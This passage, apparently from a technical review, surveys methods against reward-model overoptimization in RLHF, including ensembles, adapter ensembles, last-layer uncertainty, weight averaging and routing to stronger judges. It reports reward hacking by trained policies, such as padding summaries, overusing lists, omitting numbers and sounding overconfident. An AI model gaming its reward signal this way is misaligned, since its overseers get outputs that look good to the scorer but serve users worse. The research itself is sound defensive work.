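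There are still reasons for some caution about these results. Coste and colleagues had found that ensembles of three models did noticeably worse than ensembles of four. Ono and colleagues list the settings they tried for each of the other methods, but none for the ensemble's penalty. Several results, including the ensemble's on the larger policies and on both instruction tasks, come from a single run. Like Dai and colleagues, Ono and colleagues were comparing rival methods with their own. BSPO, which won the 2025 comparison, did worse than ordinary training in two of the six cases here, in an implementation they had to write themselves.

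Even so, the claim that ensembles remove the need for early stopping has not held up outside its original setting. One likely reason is that, as Afrin and Shihab point out, reward models trained from different seeds don't necessarily make different errors, particularly on the answers that optimization reaches. Eisenstein and colleagues had already found in 2023 that ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it. Neither the gold-model experiments described here nor the test with GPT-4o used people to judge the final answers, and the largest policy had 7 billion parameters.

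### Memory, time and use in practice

Coste and colleagues presented ensembles as a defence that takes relatively little compute. A larger reward model also reduces overoptimization but requires its own pretraining, whereas a finetune ensemble only needs several short training runs from an existing network. Five of their 44-million-parameter models together have less than a sixth as many parameters as the policy.

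With larger reward models, the main problem is memory. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (2024) notes that all the members have to be on the GPUs at once while the policy trains. A reward model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so the weights of five alone would fill an 80-gigabyte GPU. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues call full ensembles infeasible for sufficiently large models and propose that members share everything except the output layer.

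An ensemble need not increase running time much if its members are small. In the experiments of Ono and colleagues, a training step for the smallest policy took 7.5 seconds both with three small reward models and with one larger one. BSPO took 9.9 seconds and AdvPO 10.9. Full-sized members would have required more memory. Searching for high-scoring answers can also take more compute than the ensemble. Coste and colleagues used about 700 GPU-hours to generate and score 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts.

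It is unclear whether any laboratory trains its released models against a full ensemble, and two published accounts each describe a pipeline that used a single reward model. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the developers of an early pipeline tried reward models with up to 175 billion parameters, found them unstable and expensive, and settled on one 6-billion-parameter model for policies of every size. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a detailed account of how a team trained a language model it then released, describes a single open reward model with 8 billion parameters. The team added a penalty on answer length, which directly targets a known bias and doesn't require reward models to disagree about it.

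## Cheaper estimates of reward uncertainty

The members of a finetune ensemble are near-copies of one pretrained network, so most of the memory they use stores nearly identical weights. Several research groups have tried to estimate uncertainty from a single network with small additions or none, which saves a lot of memory. But the estimate then depends on that network's internal representation of an answer, and can't reflect information missing from it.

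### Several output heads on one network

A reward model converts an answer into a list of numbers, the features φ. Its last layer multiplies them by weights w to give the score w·φ. Ahmed and colleagues attached three such last layers, called *heads*, to one network and took the lowest of the three scores. One pass through the network produces all three. In a network with 4,096 features, an extra head adds about 4,096 weights, while a separate model adds hundreds of millions or billions.

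Two heads with weights w₁ and w₂ differ by (w₁ − w₂)·φ on an answer with features φ. If the features stay fixed while the heads learn, Bradley-Terry training moves each head's weights only in directions in which the two answers of some training pair differ, and it pulls all the heads toward the same values there. In every other direction, each head keeps its random starting weights. The heads therefore disagree about answers whose features the training comparisons did not cover, which is the kind of epistemic uncertainty a penalty needs. But if the network has no feature that distinguishes a real citation from an invented one, each head will give both the same score.

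Ahmed and colleagues trained the shared network along with the heads and compared it with a full ensemble of three models. The policy and the reward models had 1.3 billion parameters and the gold model had 6.7 billion, all from OPT, Meta's family of open models. Over 15 epochs of PPO on AlpacaFarm instructions, the gold score rose and then fell, as usual, with a single reward model. The three heads did better, reaching gold scores similar to the full ensemble's, averaged over three seeds. They also needed one epoch of reward training, compared with three for each separate model.

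Matching an ensemble of three is a modest achievement, given how badly such ensembles did in later tests by Ono and colleagues. Ahmed and colleagues also cite earlier work on summaries in which heads on a shared network improved calibration, but the heads' uncertainty was only weakly related to the reward model's errors. They suggest more open-ended instructions leave more epistemic uncertainty for the heads to detect.

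### Adapters trained to differ

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) lets ensemble members differ throughout the network instead of only in the last layer. It leaves a pretrained weight matrix W fixed and adds the product BA of two thin matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, B and A at rank 8 together hold about 66,000 numbers, or 0.4 percent of the 16.8 million in W.

In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained five such adapters on one base model. For a reward model with 7 billion parameters, this required tuning only 1.25 percent as many parameters. It saves memory more than time, because each answer still needs a pass through the network with every adapter.

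Each adapter's B matrix starts at zero, so all five models are identical when training begins, and Zhai and colleagues found that ordinary adapters gave poor uncertainty estimates. They therefore stacked the adapters' A matrices and trained the adapters to have a high ratio between the stack's nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values) and its Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). For two adapters with one row each, both of length 1, the ratio is 1 if the rows are identical and √2 if they are perpendicular. Dividing by the Frobenius norm keeps the ratio from rising just because the weights grow.

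This makes the adapters respond to different directions in their input, but it doesn't ensure that their scores differ where the reward model is wrong. The loss also fits only the *average* of the five scores to the comparisons. In a conventional ensemble, each member has to fit the comparisons on its own, which pushes the members to agree on familiar answers. Here the loss doesn't penalize the adapters for disagreeing on those answers, as long as the average is right.

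Even so, the diversity term improved the estimates in a summarization test. Disagreement among ordinary adapters rose sharply over the first 50 nats of KL distance, which made it hard to tell good answers from the overoptimized ones that appeared between roughly 50 and 100 nats. With the diversity term, disagreement rose gradually. On human comparisons of chatbot answers, accuracy was 68.5 percent for a single fully tuned 7-billion-parameter model, 71.0 percent for ordinary adapters and 72.0 percent for diverse ones.

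Zhai and colleagues also report slightly lower calibration errors for the adapters, but all the errors lie between 0.48 and 0.52. These figures are hard to interpret because, by the usual definition, a model that gave every pair a probability of 50 percent would have an error of only about 0.2.

In the policy experiment on summaries, a 6-billion-parameter gold model supplied the preferences. Maximizing the adapters' mean score still led to overoptimization, but subtracting a multiple of the scores' standard deviation from the mean eliminated it. The penalized policies also outscored policies trained with a single fully tuned reward model on summaries and chatbot answers. Zhai and colleagues didn't include a full ensemble, so we can't tell from their results how much worse the adapters perform than one. They acknowledge that the penalty may be too conservative for good answers that are only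 slightly unusual.

### Distance from the data in the last layer

A single reward model is enough to check whether an answer's features resemble those in the training data. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, compute

U = b · √(φᵀM⁻¹φ), where M = λI + Σ φφᵀ

The sum covers all the answers in the preference data, I is the identity matrix, λ is a small constant and b sets the scale.

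Suppose a model has two features and b = λ = 1. Over the training answers, the squares of the first feature add up to 99 and the second feature is always zero. Then M = diag(100, 1), the matrix with 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and its inverse is diag(0.01, 1).

| Features of the new answer | φᵀM⁻¹φ | Uncertainty U |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1.01 | 1.005 |

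A step in the poorly covered direction adds ten times as much uncertainty as an equal step in the well-covered one. The last answer's familiar feature does not offset its unfamiliar one. If the reward model scores the first answer 2.0 and the second 2.5, subtracting U gives 1.9 and 1.5, which reverses their order.

The formula resembles the margin that Zhu and colleagues derived for linear rewards, but their matrix is built from the differences between the answers in each pair. If the first feature has the same value in both answers of every training pair, the comparisons contain no information about its weight. A matrix built from differences would then give the first answer an uncertainty of 1, but M is still diag(100, 1), so U is still 0.1.

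Zhang and colleagues prove that U plus a constant bounds the reward model's error, assuming an infinitely wide network. They drop the constant because it is the same for every answer. However, the errors the constant covers may differ between answers, and U doesn't measure them. It also doesn't measure bias in the labels, such as annotators overrating long answers.

The calculation takes little compute. With 4,096 features, M⁻¹ has about 17 million entries, and a developer computes them only once. Each new answer then requires about 17 million multiplications, far fewer than the billions in a single pass through a 7-billion-parameter network.

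To test the estimate, Zhang and colleagues used a gold model with 13 billion parameters and a reward model and policy with 7 billion each, all based on Meta's Llama. They recorded answers every ten steps of PPO. U rose as the gap between the reward model's score and the gold score widened, both on summaries and on chatbot answers. They plotted U beside the disagreement of three 7-billion-parameter models, but they claim U is better only than an ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models. On summaries, the smaller ensemble's disagreement didn't rise steadily with the gap, and using five models didn't help. The policy experiments didn't include the 7-billion-parameter ensemble.

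### Models that output a distribution

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) still compute the reward as a product of features and weights, θ·Φ, but replace both with probability distributions. The network outputs a distribution over the non-negative features θ for each answer, while all answers share one distribution over the non-negative weights Φ. Duan and colleagues use the spread of θ to represent aleatoric uncertainty and the spread of Φ to represent epistemic uncertainty.

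If θ is held fixed and the weights are independent, the variance of the reward is

Σ θₖ² · Var(Φₖ)

This is the last-layer formula with a diagonal matrix, so this model also captures only uncertainty about how to weight factors it already has. Its main defence comes from training, which favors values near zero, rather than from a penalty. Many factors therefore get almost no weight, and Duan and colleagues expect spurious cues such as length to be among them.

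They tested this on pairs in which the worse answer was deliberately longer and better formatted. The correlation between length and score was 0.49 for an ordinary reward model and 0.12 for theirs. An ensemble misses this kind of length bias because its members share it. After training on 40,000 comparisons with a 2-billion-parameter base, their model scored 72.5 percent on RewardBench, a test of reward model accuracy, compared with 65.2 for the ensemble and 64.5 for a single model.

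The evidence from policy training is weaker. Duan and colleagues ran PPO on two 8-billion-parameter models and tested them on eight benchmarks, mostly of knowledge and reasoning. They report average gains of 12.2 and 6.6 points, but their averages for the starting models don't match the individual results. Correcting these averages reduces the gains to 7.5 and 0.2 points, and two of the eight benchmarks account for almost all of the 7.5-point gain. Two human experts also compared 50 pairs of answers. They preferred the trained policy's answer to the starting model's in 51 percent of cases and judged 18 percent to be ties. None of these tests included a policy trained with an ensemble.

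*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* presents UARM, a method that predicts a range of possible rewards. UARM learns from numerical ratings instead of comparisons, and its network outputs several *quantiles*. The 90 percent quantile, for example, is the value that the rating should fall below nine times out of ten. For this quantile, the training loss is 0.9 per point when the prediction is too low and 0.1 per point when it is too high. UARM uses the median as the score.

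Predicted ranges are often too narrow, so UARM corrects them with *conformal prediction*, a method that sets the width of an interval from held-out examples:

1. The quantiles divide the possible ratings for each answer into bins that should be equally probable.
2. For each held-out answer, UARM counts how many adjacent bins it needs to cover the actual rating, always choosing the narrowest block of that many bins.
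3. It finds the count that is sufficient for 90 percent of the held-out answers.
4. Each new answer gets the narrowest block with that many bins as its interval.

For new answers drawn from the same source as the held-out ones, the interval contains the rating at least 90 percent of the time on average. This guarantee holds whatever the shape of the errors, but it doesn't cover answers a policy finds by searching for high scores, because these come from a different source. As with MOPO's penalty, the interval's width also reflects a spread that the network predicts, which is largely aleatoric.

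The experiments measured how well each method predicted ratings on the half of the test answers it was most certain about. On UltraFeedback, UARM explained 79 percent of the variance in the ratings, compared with 63 percent for a deep ensemble. It also led on the other two datasets. The paper's abstract says UARM reduces reward hacking, but the experiments involve no policy training, which the paper leaves to future work.

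A ranking across a whole test set may also poorly predict performance in GRPO, which compares answers to the same prompt. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal*, a survey of uncertainty methods by Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), describes a similar problem with reasoning models, whose confidence scores often fail to separate right from wrong solutions to the same question even when they match accuracy well overall.

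### Averaging weights instead of scores

Several fine-tuned reward models can also be merged into one. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) trained up to ten of them from one pretrained network, varying the order of the data, the learning rate and other settings, and then averaged their weights. The merged model needs no more memory or time to run than any one of them. Averaging fails for networks trained from scratch, but it works here because the shared pretraining keeps the models' weights close enough together.

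In a simplified two-layer model, if only some training runs learn a feature, averaging the models' weights reduces its effect more than averaging their scores does. If a fraction p of the runs learns the feature, averaging the scores multiplies its effect by p. Averaging the weights multiplies it by p², because the averaging applies to both the layer that detects the feature and the layer that rewards it. A quirk learned in one run out of five therefore keeps 0.2 of its effect in the averaged score but only 0.04 in the merged model. A length bias that every run learns keeps its full effect in both.

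Merging therefore removes the errors on which models disagree and keeps the ones they share. It also leaves a single score, with no disagreement to penalize. A developer could keep the original models to measure disagreement, but would then have to run all of them, as with an ensemble.

In a summarization experiment, a policy trained with a merged reward model beat one trained with a single reward model 79.4 percent of the time, as judged by PaLM-L, a larger Google model that had also labeled the training data. Merging six models delayed overoptimization but didn't eliminate it, and merging ten delayed it further without raising the peak score. Averaging the scores of two models did worse than merging, even when only two models were merged. Ramé and colleagues limited the ensemble to two members to save compute and didn't test a pessimistic rule, so the experiment doesn't settle whether merging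 beats a full ensemble with a penalty.

### Subtracting the estimate or assuming the worst case

Zhang and colleagues tried two ways of using their last-layer estimate. One subtracts a multiple of U from each answer's score. The other, AdvPO, looks for the last-layer weights that make the policy as a whole look worst, among all those that are plausible given the data. It compares the policy with a set of reference answers, such as good answers written by people. Write g for the policy's average features minus the average features of the reference answers. The worst-case improvement over the references is then

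w·g − b · √(gᵀM⁻¹g)

AdvPO is less pessimistic because its adversary must choose one set of weights for all answers, while the adversary behind the entropic formula can choose a new set for each answer. Suppose a policy gives answers with features (1, 1) and (1, −1) equally often, M is again diag(100, 1) and the reference features average zero. Subtracting U lowers each score by 1.005. AdvPO subtracts only 0.1, because the policy's average features are (1, 0) and any change in the second weight raises one answer's score by as much as it lowers the other's. If the policy shifted to giving only answers with features (1, 1), AdvPO's penalty would rise to 1.005.

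For the policy comparison, Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on human preferences and used GPT-4 and human labelers to judge the answers. The table shows the percentages of wins and losses, and nearly all the rest were ties.

| Policy | Opponent | Chatbot answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracting U | Ordinary PPO | 33.5–27.0 | 50–30 |
| Subtracting U | Three 3B models | 39.5–31.0 | 64–26 |
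| AdvPO | Ordinary PPO | 31.0–20.0 | 75–18 |
| AdvPO | PPO with reference answers | 35.5–25.0 | 55–39 |
| AdvPO | Three 3B models | 43.0–30.5 | 77–20 |
| AdvPO | Five LoRA adapters | 65.5–19.0 | 84–16 |
| AdvPO | AdvPO without reference answers | 36.5–30.5 | 74–17 |

Much of AdvPO's advantage on summaries comes from the reference answers. When PPO also uses them, AdvPO's lead shrinks from 57 points to 16. The smaller lead better measures what the uncertainty estimate contributes. AdvPO also beat the three-model ensemble in four of the six later comparisons by Ono and colleagues, so its success isn't limited to its developers' own tests.

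### Giving uncertain answers less weight

UARM would use its intervals to change how much each answer affects a GRPO update. It converts the width of answer i's interval into a noise variance Nᵢ and subtracts the group's average noise from the variance of its scores. The remainder, S, estimates how much the answers really differ. Instead of dividing an answer's lead over the group average μ by the standard deviation of the scores, UARM uses

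S / (S + Nᵢ) · (rᵢ − μ) / √S

The paper illustrates the problem with four answers to a request for a brief tip. A good answer scores 8, a verbose one full of buzzwords scores 20, and the group average is 9. Ordinary GRPO gives the good answer a weight of −0.15 in the update and the verbose one 1.66. If the noise variance is 100 for the verbose answer and 1 for the others, UARM reduces the verbose answer's weight to 0.40, but it also lowers the good answer's weight to −0.22. Training continues to discourage the good answer because UARM still uses the ordinary average, which the verbose answer inflates.

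Weighting slows the exploitation of an overrated answer but can't reverse it, because multiplying an update by a positive number doesn't change its sign. Subtracting a large enough penalty can change the sign. But weighting still works when every answer in a group is equally uncertain, whereas a subtracted penalty cancels out. For example, if the scores have a variance of 4 and every answer has a noise variance of 3, UARM halves the whole update.

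Singha applies a similar discount to rewards in grid worlds and simulated robots, with three synthetic annotators in place of people, and reports up to 93.6 percent fewer reward-hacking incidents. But discounting the reward itself requires a meaningful zero point, because halving a reward of −4 gives −2, which makes a bad option look better. UARM avoids this by discounting an answer's distance from the group average.

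### Sending uncertain cases to a stronger judge

A penalty lowers the score of an uncertain answer even if the answer is excellent. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) instead send uncertain cases to a language model that reasons before giving a verdict, and use a fast reward model for the rest, which are the majority. On the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a model prefers correct content over attractive style, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was right 78.9 percent of the time, while a leading conventional reward model was right 46.6 percent of the time, slightly worse than guessing. But the reasoning model is far too slow to assess every answer during training.

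Xu and colleagues' reward model reads two answers together and predicts the difference between their scores. This avoids the arbitrary constants that can make separately trained reward models appear to disagree. It also estimates uncertainty from its last layer, using features of the pair:

u = √(1 + λ · φᵀΣφ)

Σ has the same role as M⁻¹, and the model divides its predicted difference by u. With λ = 1 and the uncertainties of 0.1 and 1 from the earlier example, a lead of 2 points shrinks to 1.99 or 1.41. The predicted preference, originally 88 percent, stays at about 88 percent in the first case and falls to 80 percent in the second. Dividing by u doesn't change the sign of the difference, so it never changes which answer wins, although the judge can.

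The router sends a pair to the judge when u exceeds a threshold. A predicted preference close to 50 percent isn't enough, because it may reflect differences of taste, which a better judge can't resolve. The judge's verdict (a win for either answer or a tie) replaces the model's prediction. For each answer, training uses the average of its differences from the others in its group.

The model was wrong more often on pairs with higher u in both RewardBench and RM-Bench, and u was higher on these benchmarks than on the model's own training data. Routing by u also gave higher accuracy and better policies than sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs to the judge. Random routing is the right baseline for testing whether u is informative, but the experiments don't show whether an ensemble would choose better pairs to send. Comparing answers in pairs also adds computation, since a group of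 eight answers contains 28 pairs.

Here it is worse for u to be too low than too high. If u is too low, the judge never sees the pair, and the reward model's mistake enters training uncorrected. If u is too high, the developer pays for an unnecessary verdict, whereas a penalty might have rejected a good answer.

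## Evidence that models sharing pretraining share errors

The members of a finetune ensemble start from one pretrained network, so they may well be wrong on the same inputs. Their disagreement would then be a poor indicator of error. Two researchers raised this suspicion in 2022, and later experiments have tested parts of it.

### Disagreement that barely tracks error

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, wanted to reduce the number of human labels needed. *Active learning* uses a model to select the examples people label next, and an obvious choice is those on which an ensemble disagrees most. To build the ensemble, they copied one pretrained network with 417 million parameters, gave each copy a new random last layer, and fine-tuned all the weights on the Reddit summary comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. They trained each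 copy on its own random half of the comparisons to make the copies differ more.

The ensemble then selected 4,096 comparisons for labeling, each time taking the most informative of 16 random candidates. Selecting by disagreement did no better than selecting at random, and neither did selecting the pairs with a predicted preference closest to 50 percent, which tends to pick pairs that people disagree on.

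The selection strategy could have been at fault rather than the uncertainty estimates, so Gleave and Irving also tested the estimates directly. They trained an "oracle" model on all the human comparisons and used its predicted probabilities to generate labels for a new ensemble. Because they then knew the correct probability for every pair, they could check whether the members disagreed more on pairs where the ensemble's prediction was further from it. The rank correlation between disagreement and error (1 means the same ordering, 0 means no relation) was 0.25 with three members and reached its highest value, 0.36, with 42.

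A correlation of 0.36 means that disagreement explains about 13 percent of the variation in error. If the relation is roughly normal, then for two pairs picked at random, the one with more disagreement has the larger error about 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Yet the ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, so when it gave a summary a 70 percent chance of being preferred, people preferred it about 70 percent of the time. Good overall calibration can't be used to identify which individual predictions are wrong.

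Gleave and Irving suspected that shared pretraining was the cause, but they had no separately pretrained networks for comparison. They noted that most successful uncertainty estimates came from networks trained from scratch, and that choosing comparisons by disagreement had helped in about three quarters of the tasks in earlier work on simulated robots and Atari games. Fine-tuning needs few labels because it keeps a model close to the pretrained network, which also keeps the ensemble members alike. Another possible explanation is that summarization is a narrow task, so random comparisons may be about as informative as any others. The ensemble may also have been too small, since the correlation was still rising with the number of members, and they thought that thousands might be enough. Their main suggestion was to pretrain several smaller models instead of one large one.

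### Five pretraining runs, twenty-five reward models

Eisenstein and colleagues made the missing comparison between reward models that share pretraining and reward models that don't. They pretrained fifteen versions of T5, a Google language model, from scratch, five each at 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. Networks of the same size differed only in their random seed, which determined their initial weights and which sample of a large web corpus they were trained on. The team then fine-tuned each network five times for each task with different seeds, which produced 25 reward models for each size and task. Within each set of 25, all the models have the same size, architecture and preference data, but only some pairs share their pretraining.

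The reward models learned from human comparisons in two of the three tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and answering as a helpful assistant. In the third task, summarizing news articles, they learned to judge whether one text follows from another, and the aim was to produce summaries consistent with the articles.

The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out data, so accuracy would have given a developer little reason to prefer one over another. The 3-billion-parameter models averaged 71.4 percent on Reddit summaries with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and the standard deviation never exceeded 1.2 points for any size or task.

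The models diverged once a search used them. Each model picked its favorite of 64 summaries, and the others then scored the winner. The table shows the average scores:

| Size of each model | Random summary | Winner, by the model that picked it | Winner, by models with the same pretraining | Winner, by models with different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 0.60 | 1.99 | 1.91 | 1.71 |
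| 770 million | 0.79 | 2.91 | 2.74 | 2.35 |
| 3 billion | 0.67 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |

The optimizer's curse predicts that a model will overrate its own pick, but scores from models with the same pretraining reveal surprisingly little of this overrating. At 770 million parameters, models with different pretraining scored the pick 0.56 points lower than the model that chose it, while models with the same pretraining scored it only 0.16 points lower. Across the two tasks with human comparisons and all three sizes, the gap for models with the same pretraining was between 27 and 59 percent of the gap for models with different pretraining. The true overrating may be larger than either gap, because even the separately pretrained models learned from the same comparisons and from pretraining text in the same corpus.

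Given 16 summaries, two 3-billion-parameter reward models also ranked the same one highest more often when they shared pretraining (57 percent of the time) than when they didn't (40 percent). During reinforcement learning, the reward models increasingly disagreed on how to rank the policy's outputs, most of all when the KL penalty was weak and the models had different pretraining.

Eisenstein and colleagues call this *underspecification*. The comparisons don't determine how a reward model should score unfamiliar text, so its scores there depend on incidental features of training, including the pretraining seed. Their results are much better evidence than Gleave and Irving had that shared pretraining makes reward models alike. But they don't measure how well disagreement among separately pretrained models predicts their errors, and none of the work described here repeats the rank-correlation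 test on these networks.

### What separate pretraining gains

The next experiments compared five-member finetune ensembles with five-member *pretrain ensembles*, in which each reward model comes from a separately pretrained network. The evaluation used a larger reward model, based on the 11-billion-parameter T5-XXL and trained on the same human comparisons. The table shows the percentage of cases in which this larger model scored the best-of-n answer above an answer from the starting policy, when the ensembles used the mean of their members' scores. The value of n was 64 for summaries and 32 for assistant answers.

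| Task and size of each model | Single model | Finetune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million | 68.5 | 70.0 | 72.1 |
| Summaries, 770 million | 79.2 | 81.4 | 85.0 |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 85.3 | 87.3 | 90.0 |
| Assistant, 220 million | 72.7 | 74.1 | 75.2 |
| Assistant, 770 million | 75.9 | 77.6 | 79.2 |
| Assistant, 3 billion | 77.9 | 80.5 | 81.6 |

On summaries, switching from a finetune ensemble to a pretrain ensemble helped more than switching from a single model to a finetune ensemble. Model size also mattered, since five separately pretrained models of 770 million parameters each (3.9 billion in total) did about as well on summaries as one model of 3 billion.

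Conservative rules for combining the rewards added very little over the mean. For the largest pretrain ensemble on summaries, the win rate was 90.0 percent with the mean, 89.5 with the mean minus one standard deviation, 88.9 with the median and 88.3 with the minimum. The conservative rules did slightly better than the mean only for the smallest models on summaries. Most of the gain in best-of-n came from averaging, as in the gold-model experiments of 2023.

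The judge was trained on the same comparisons as the ensembles, so it might have shared their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM 2, a large Google language model not trained on those comparisons, to judge the results for the largest reward models. Its judgments again favored pretrain ensembles on summaries. On assistant answers, the two kinds of ensemble did not differ significantly, though both beat single models.

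For reinforcement learning, the team trained a separate policy for each of several KL weights and let each one run roughly to convergence. These are the T5-XXL judge's average scores for Reddit summaries, again with the mean rule:

| Size of each model | KL weight | Single model | Finetune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 0.03 | −0.46 | −0.46 | −0.34 |
| 220 million | 0.01 | −1.78 | −1.31 | −0.82 |
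| 770 million | 0.03 | 1.51 | 1.66 | 1.85 |
| 770 million | 0.01 | 1.43 | 1.56 | 2.04 |
| 3 billion | 0.03 | 1.59 | 2.09 | 2.00 |
| 3 billion | 0.01 | 1.73 | 2.36 | 2.37 |

A smaller KL weight lets the policy pursue the learned score harder, so a drop in the judge's score from 0.03 to 0.01 is a sign of overoptimization. With 770-million-parameter models, the score dropped for the single model and the finetune ensemble but rose for the pretrain ensemble. With the smallest models it dropped in every case, though least for the pretrain ensemble. With the largest, nothing dropped, and the two kinds of ensemble tied under the mean rule. (Under the mean minus one standard deviation, the pretrain ensemble led by 2.40 to 2.17.)

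The difference was starker with the smallest models on the assistant task. At a KL weight of 0.025, the pretrain ensemble's policy scored 1.22, the finetune ensemble's 0.04 and the single model's −0.35.

Win rates judged by PaLM 2 fell as the policies moved further from their starting point, revealing more reward hacking than the T5-XXL judge detected. A judge trained on the same comparisons as the reward models can evidently miss some of their errors.

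For news summaries, both kinds of ensemble helped only slightly, with little difference between them. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that optimizing for factual consistency has a simple solution, writing very little, that every reward model scores highly.

### Reward hacks that survive separate pretraining

The win rates improved, but the policies also developed odd behaviors. Eisenstein and colleagues identified five by hand and tracked them through reinforcement learning with pretrain ensembles of 770-million-parameter reward models, combined using the mean rule.

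- About 8 percent of the assistant answers in the preference data contained a list. After training, about 50 percent of the policy's answers did.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length.
- Reddit summaries also copied more. The longest sequence of characters that a summary shared with the original post doubled.
- News summaries became shorter.
- News summaries contained far fewer numbers. A summary without numbers can't get one wrong, so leaving them out is a safe way to seem consistent with the article.

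The human comparisons only partly explain this. Annotators slightly preferred longer summaries and ones that copied more, and optimization greatly amplified both. But they showed no overall preference for lists, which were about equally common among preferred and rejected answers. The reward models may have linked lists to some other feature of good answers, or the tendency may come from pretraining. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

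Lists are also the weakest example of a unanimous error. When a policy was trained against each member separately, lists rose to about 50 percent for only three of the five. The ensemble used the mean, so a rule that penalizes disagreement might have slowed the growth of lists. Such a rule seems less likely to have helped with the news summaries, which lost their numbers whichever member the policy trained against.

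Eisenstein and colleagues' proposed explanation is that ensembles estimate uncertainty fairly well near the decision boundary, where the data only slightly favor one verdict over another, but underestimate it far from the training data. A policy can move into regions where all the ensemble members extrapolate wrongly in the same way.

For example, suppose five reward models add 0.18, 0.19, 0.20, 0.21 and 0.22 points to a summary's score for every ten extra words. If a policy lengthens its summaries from 30 words to 60, the mean score rises by 0.60 and the standard deviation by only 0.04. At 330 words, the mean has risen by 6.0 and the standard deviation by 0.42. Disagreement grows with distance from the data, but the undeserved reward grows about 14 times as fast, so subtracting one standard deviation removes only about 7% of it.

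Eisenstein and colleagues expect the same problem in other methods that don't account for distance from the data, such as *Monte Carlo dropout*, which gets a range of predictions from a single network by randomly switching off parts of it.

### Why the first two ensemble studies disagreed

Two months earlier, Coste and colleagues had reached much more favorable conclusions about conservative ensembles. They used finetune ensembles, the kind that Eisenstein and colleagues found weaker, so more diverse members can't explain the difference. A weaker best-of-n search can't explain it either, because Coste and colleagues used a far larger one.

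The main difference is that Coste and colleagues used labels from a gold model, while Eisenstein and colleagues used labels from human annotators. Human annotators' choices can contain patterns that every reward model learns and then exaggerates. An ensemble can only reduce or expose errors that vary between training runs. This fits the finding that conservative rules helped most with the smallest T5 models, whose scores probably varied most.

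The two teams also looked for failure in different ways. Coste and colleagues watched for a fall in the gold score, a method that can miss errors the judge shares with the reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues ran into this problem with the 770-million-parameter pretrain ensemble. The doubling in summary length occurred at a KL weight of 0.01, where the T5-XXL judge's score was still rising, to 2.04. They noticed the hack, which did not show up in that score, because they measured the summaries themselves.

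The teams also differed, though less, in how they traced the effect of optimization. Coste and colleagues tracked each policy through a single training run. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a new policy for each KL weight, arguing that a policy partway through training may not yet have reached the highest reward available at its distance from the starting policy. Further optimization gives a policy more chance to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

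Both results are consistent with *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), which proves that an ensemble's policy approaches the best achievable gold reward as members are added, if the proxies are unbiased. The gap then shrinks in proportion to the inverse square root of the number of members. The paper adds that models fine-tuned from one base may develop correlated errors, which limit how much of the gold reward an ensemble can recover.

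### Inherited preferences in newer reward models

Repeating the T5 experiment at current model sizes would require pretraining several large networks from scratch. Recent studies have instead compared reward models built on networks from different developers. These networks differ in much more than a random seed, which makes the comparisons less controlled but should make it easier to find models with different errors.

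Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined ten leading open reward models based on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer. Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about *agency*, such as "success" and "freedom", and Gemma-based models to words about *communion*, such as "love" and "friends". In earlier work with the same method, the choice of base model explained more than a quarter of the variance in how differently the reward models ranked words. One developer had trained a reward model on each base with the same preference data, and the top answers were still variations of "Freedom" for Llama and "Love" for Gemma.

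The same difference appeared in the underlying language models before any reward training. To see whether training removes it, the team trained reward models on a 3-billion-parameter Llama network and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma network, using identical data and settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed open. In runs with different amounts of data, the gap largely disappeared at about 100,000 comparisons, though a reward model based on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both. Eisenstein and colleagues had only about 22,000 comparisons for their assistant reward models.

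The result shows directly that a reward model's scores partly reflect its base model rather than its labels, although it covers single words, not full answers, and preferring "love" to "freedom" isn't an error. Five reward models fine-tuned from Gemma would probably all rank "love" above "freedom", and their agreement would be very weak evidence of what the annotators wanted.

Using a different base model removes some shared preferences but not others. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models based on Llama, Qwen and DeBERTa, an older Microsoft network. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it began with an admission of uncertainty. When the correct answer began with such an admission, the models' accuracy fell by 22.6 percent on average. An ensemble of all five would therefore still reward a policy for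 sounding confident.

Length bias has changed since the T5 experiments. Fein and colleagues took school math problems and compared an incorrect answer with a correct one that was either about as long or almost three times as long. The DeBERTa model picked the correct answer more often when it was long. Several newer models picked it less often when it was long, probably because their developers had curated the training data against a preference for long answers and overcorrected. A policy trained against a newer model might therefore write too little instead of too much. Old and new reward models would disagree in these cases, so combining them would expose the problem, but combining several of the newer ones might not.

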